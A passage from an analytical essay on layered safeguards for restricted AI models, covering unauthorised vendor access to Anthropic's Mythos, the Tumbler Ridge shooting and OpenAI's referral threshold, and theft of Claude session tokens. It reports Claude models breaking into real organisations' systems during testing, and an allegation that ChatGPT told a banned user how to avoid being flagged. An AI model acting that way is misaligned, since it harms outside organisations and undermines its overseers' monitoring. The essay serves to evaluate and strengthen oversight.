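and the chance within the first two weeks is about 11 per cent. But both inputs are guesses, and the reported route ran through one of Anthropic's suppliers, so a shorter list of approved companies might not have closed it. Lindner also concluded that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. The incident makes that more plausible, but a route that one group found is not evidence that another group used it.

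There is no public sign that Anthropic or the vendor noticed the group before Bloomberg did. The group had access for at least 14 days, and Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that it reportedly still had access. VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had revoked the access or whether the group had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since.

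The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not use Mythos for cyberattacks. But two weeks would have been plenty of time for someone with worse intentions. According to The Next Web, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos to look for serious flaws overnight and had working exploits by the morning.

The Next Web blames a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls. An independent layer would therefore have had to work outside the vendor's environment. Anthropic's servers could have checked every request against a list of named people approved for Mythos. That would have stopped the group unless the contractor was on the list and shared the login. To cover that case, someone outside the vendor would have had to compare the vendor's account activity with the work Anthropic had hired the vendor to do. Anthropic has not said which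 of these measures it had in April.

### Finding no malicious activity

In its September misuse report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models. The only misuse case in the report that involved either was distillation. Curious outsiders can use a model without permission and without attacking anyone, so this finding is compatible with the April incident and is not evidence that Anthropic kept outsiders away from Mythos.

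How much it shows about malicious users depends on how many of them Anthropic would have detected. Suppose cases occur at random at a rate of λ (lambda) per year, and Anthropic detects a share *d* of them. The chance of detecting none in *t* years is then e^(−λdt). Mythos had been in use for about 0.4 years by the end of August. As with the alarm drills, a 5 per cent chance marks the highest rate that the clean record has not ruled out:

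λ = 3 ÷ (0.4 × d)

The true rate could still be as high as 7.5 cases a year if Anthropic detects every case, 15 if it detects half, and 75 if it detects one in ten.

Anthropic does not publish its detection rate. The April incident is a poor test of it, since an attack would probably set off more warnings than use out of curiosity. Still, the public evidence of the group's access came from the group itself, which is a bad sign.

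Victims can't be relied on to report a breach either. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations because the test environment had been configured with internet access. The earliest cases happened in April, and Anthropic disclosed them in July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed. Mythos 5 was one of the models that broke in, according to the email-security company Paubox (2026), though nobody had asked it to attack a real target.

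The clean record also can't be attributed entirely to vetting, because it has several possible explanations. Anthropic credits technical safeguards that make the models much less able to do harmful cyber work. The small number of users may have helped, and attackers may have found the weaker Claude models good enough.

### Tumbler Ridge and the second account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June for breaking its usage policy. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that staff had reviewed the account after an automated system flagged it. They did not tell the police because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's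 threshold for a referral.

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). Once the attacker's name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and told the police about that too. OpenAI's existing system for recognising banned users who sign up again had missed her.

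| Safeguard | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Flagged it in June 2025 | No known flag before the attack |
| Human review | Found a breach of policy | None known before the attack |
| Recognising a banned user | – | Failed |
| Ban | June 2025 | None before the attack |
| Referral to the police | Considered and rejected | Only after the attack |

She went unrecognised from the day she opened the second account until after the shooting. O'Leary does not give the opening date, so this could have lasted up to about eight months. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report that she discussed violent fantasies with ChatGPT in the months before the attack. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) covers a Mother Jones article, which alleges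 that ChatGPT told her, on the second account, how to avoid being flagged again. The article does not describe its sources. If the allegation is correct, the monitoring was not independent of the model, because the model was helping a user get around it.

None of this shows that either account caused the attack. A ban takes away the model's help but leaves the person free to act without it. A referral to the police might have mattered more, and they would have had more than seven months to respond. Nobody can say whether they would have found grounds to act or whether acting would have prevented the shooting.

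People disagree about who decided against the referral, and no court has settled the question. Mother Jones (2026) reports that a group of staff debated whether to notify the police, and company leaders then decided that the case fell below the threshold. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, covers 30 complaints filed in September by people present at the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the RCMP, and that the team responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved and denied that public relations played any part.

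The ban and the possible referral came out of the same flag and the same review. An independent referral would have needed a separate judgement by people with no stake in the first one. Kwon says the investigators and the legal department both report to him. Bridges and Clark treat plant supervisors as part of the same work group as their crews, and by that standard the two departments would probably count as one check. Tim Marple, a former member of the investigations team, makes the broader complaint to Bond that only people who profit from the product examine the safety systems.

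Recognising the second account is a separate problem. OpenAI found it after the attacker's name became public, which suggests that the company's records could link the account to her, though it has not said how. An identity check on every new account would have made the match easier if she had used her own document, but it would also have required hundreds of millions of people to show identification.

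### What OpenAI and Canada changed

OpenAI has since loosened its referral threshold. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still requires an imminent and credible risk, but staff may now find one even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which the software flags violent activity.

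O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account under the new rules. At least some of the rule changes were made several months before her letter, so probably before the attack. She did not say whether OpenAI reviewed its earlier bans when the rules changed. If it had done so in time, it might have referred the account while the owner was still planning the attack.

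A lower threshold also leads to more police referrals of people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 users a year for violent conversations, and five of them will go on to attack somebody. Referring all of them means 2,000 reports for each attacker. If reviewers can pick out the most worrying tenth, and that tenth includes four of the five, referring only that group means 250 reports for each attacker. These numbers are invented. The shooting shows that the old threshold missed one person who later killed, but not how many similar conversations were never followed by violence. OpenAI's statement of its new rules does not include the number of referrals they produce.

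Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that large chatbot services would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour and take emergency measures in a crisis. The maximum fine would be 5 per cent of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. But later regulations would settle how companies must comply, so the bill's general wording does not yet make clear when a provider would have to call the police.

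On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee and that members would consider amendments in the new year. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026) reported that British Columbia has separately asked for a change to the Criminal Code. Canada's privacy commissioner treats the duty to tell the authorities about risks as separate from privacy compliance, according to comments paNOW reported after a joint investigation of OpenAI.

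### Verified accounts in a thief's hands

The attacker in Tumbler Ridge got back in with a new account. A thief can instead take over an account that has already passed every check. When somebody logs in, the website gives their browser a session token, a piece of data that the browser sends with each later request to show that the user has logged in. Anyone who copies the token can use the account without the password or second login factor.

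Paubox describes a campaign in which malware on Claude users' own computers copied their Claude sessions. The malware had probably arrived with a malicious app or an unofficial download. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity, signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment methods and refunded charges the thief had already made. The incident became public because users posted Anthropic's warning emails on social media.

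Anthropic has not disclosed how many accounts the thief took over or what the thief did with them, and Paubox gives no dates that would show how long the access lasted. The refunds show that some of the activity cost account holders money. There is no evidence that the thief wanted dangerous information or that any of the accounts belonged to a restricted tier.

The incident still matters for restricted tiers, because an identity check attaches its result to the account. If a hospital's security analyst passes the check and malware later copies the session, the provider's software continues to treat the user as verified, and the thief gets the analyst's permissions. A hardware passkey protects the login but not an open session, unless the provider also ties the session to the device. Without that tie, one infected computer is enough to defeat the identity check, the login protection and the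 tier permission.

Signing everyone out ended the stolen sessions. But as Paubox points out, it did not remove the malware, which could copy the next session as soon as the user logged in again. Shorter sessions have the same weakness. If the theft happens at a random moment, a 30-day session has 15 days left on average and a 12-hour session has six hours, which is still far more than the one hour in which Claude drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application.

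An independent layer would have to use something the malware cannot reach. A provider could ask for a new selfie, taken on a separate phone, before it answers the most sensitive requests. Accepting requests only from approved internet addresses, as OpenAI does by default for GPT-6 Cyber, would stop a thief who copies the token to another computer, but not one who sends requests through the infected computer.

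Anthropic's monitoring was the layer that worked. It does not depend on the identity check because it tracks what an account does. How quickly it worked in this case is unknown.

The earlier calculation with three layers assumed that 5 per cent of attackers held a hijacked, verified account, which raised the joint PFD from 0.001 to 0.051. If the share were 0.05 per cent, the joint PFD would be only 0.0015. The Claude campaign shows that thieves can hijack accounts, but it is not evidence for either share. The analyst needs to know what share of people seeking dangerous help use somebody else's account, and a count of stolen accounts would not show this, since most thieves may only want free use of the model. A provider could begin to estimate the share by checking every account it bans for serious misuse for signs of a takeover, such as a session that suddenly moves to another country, and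 publishing the result.
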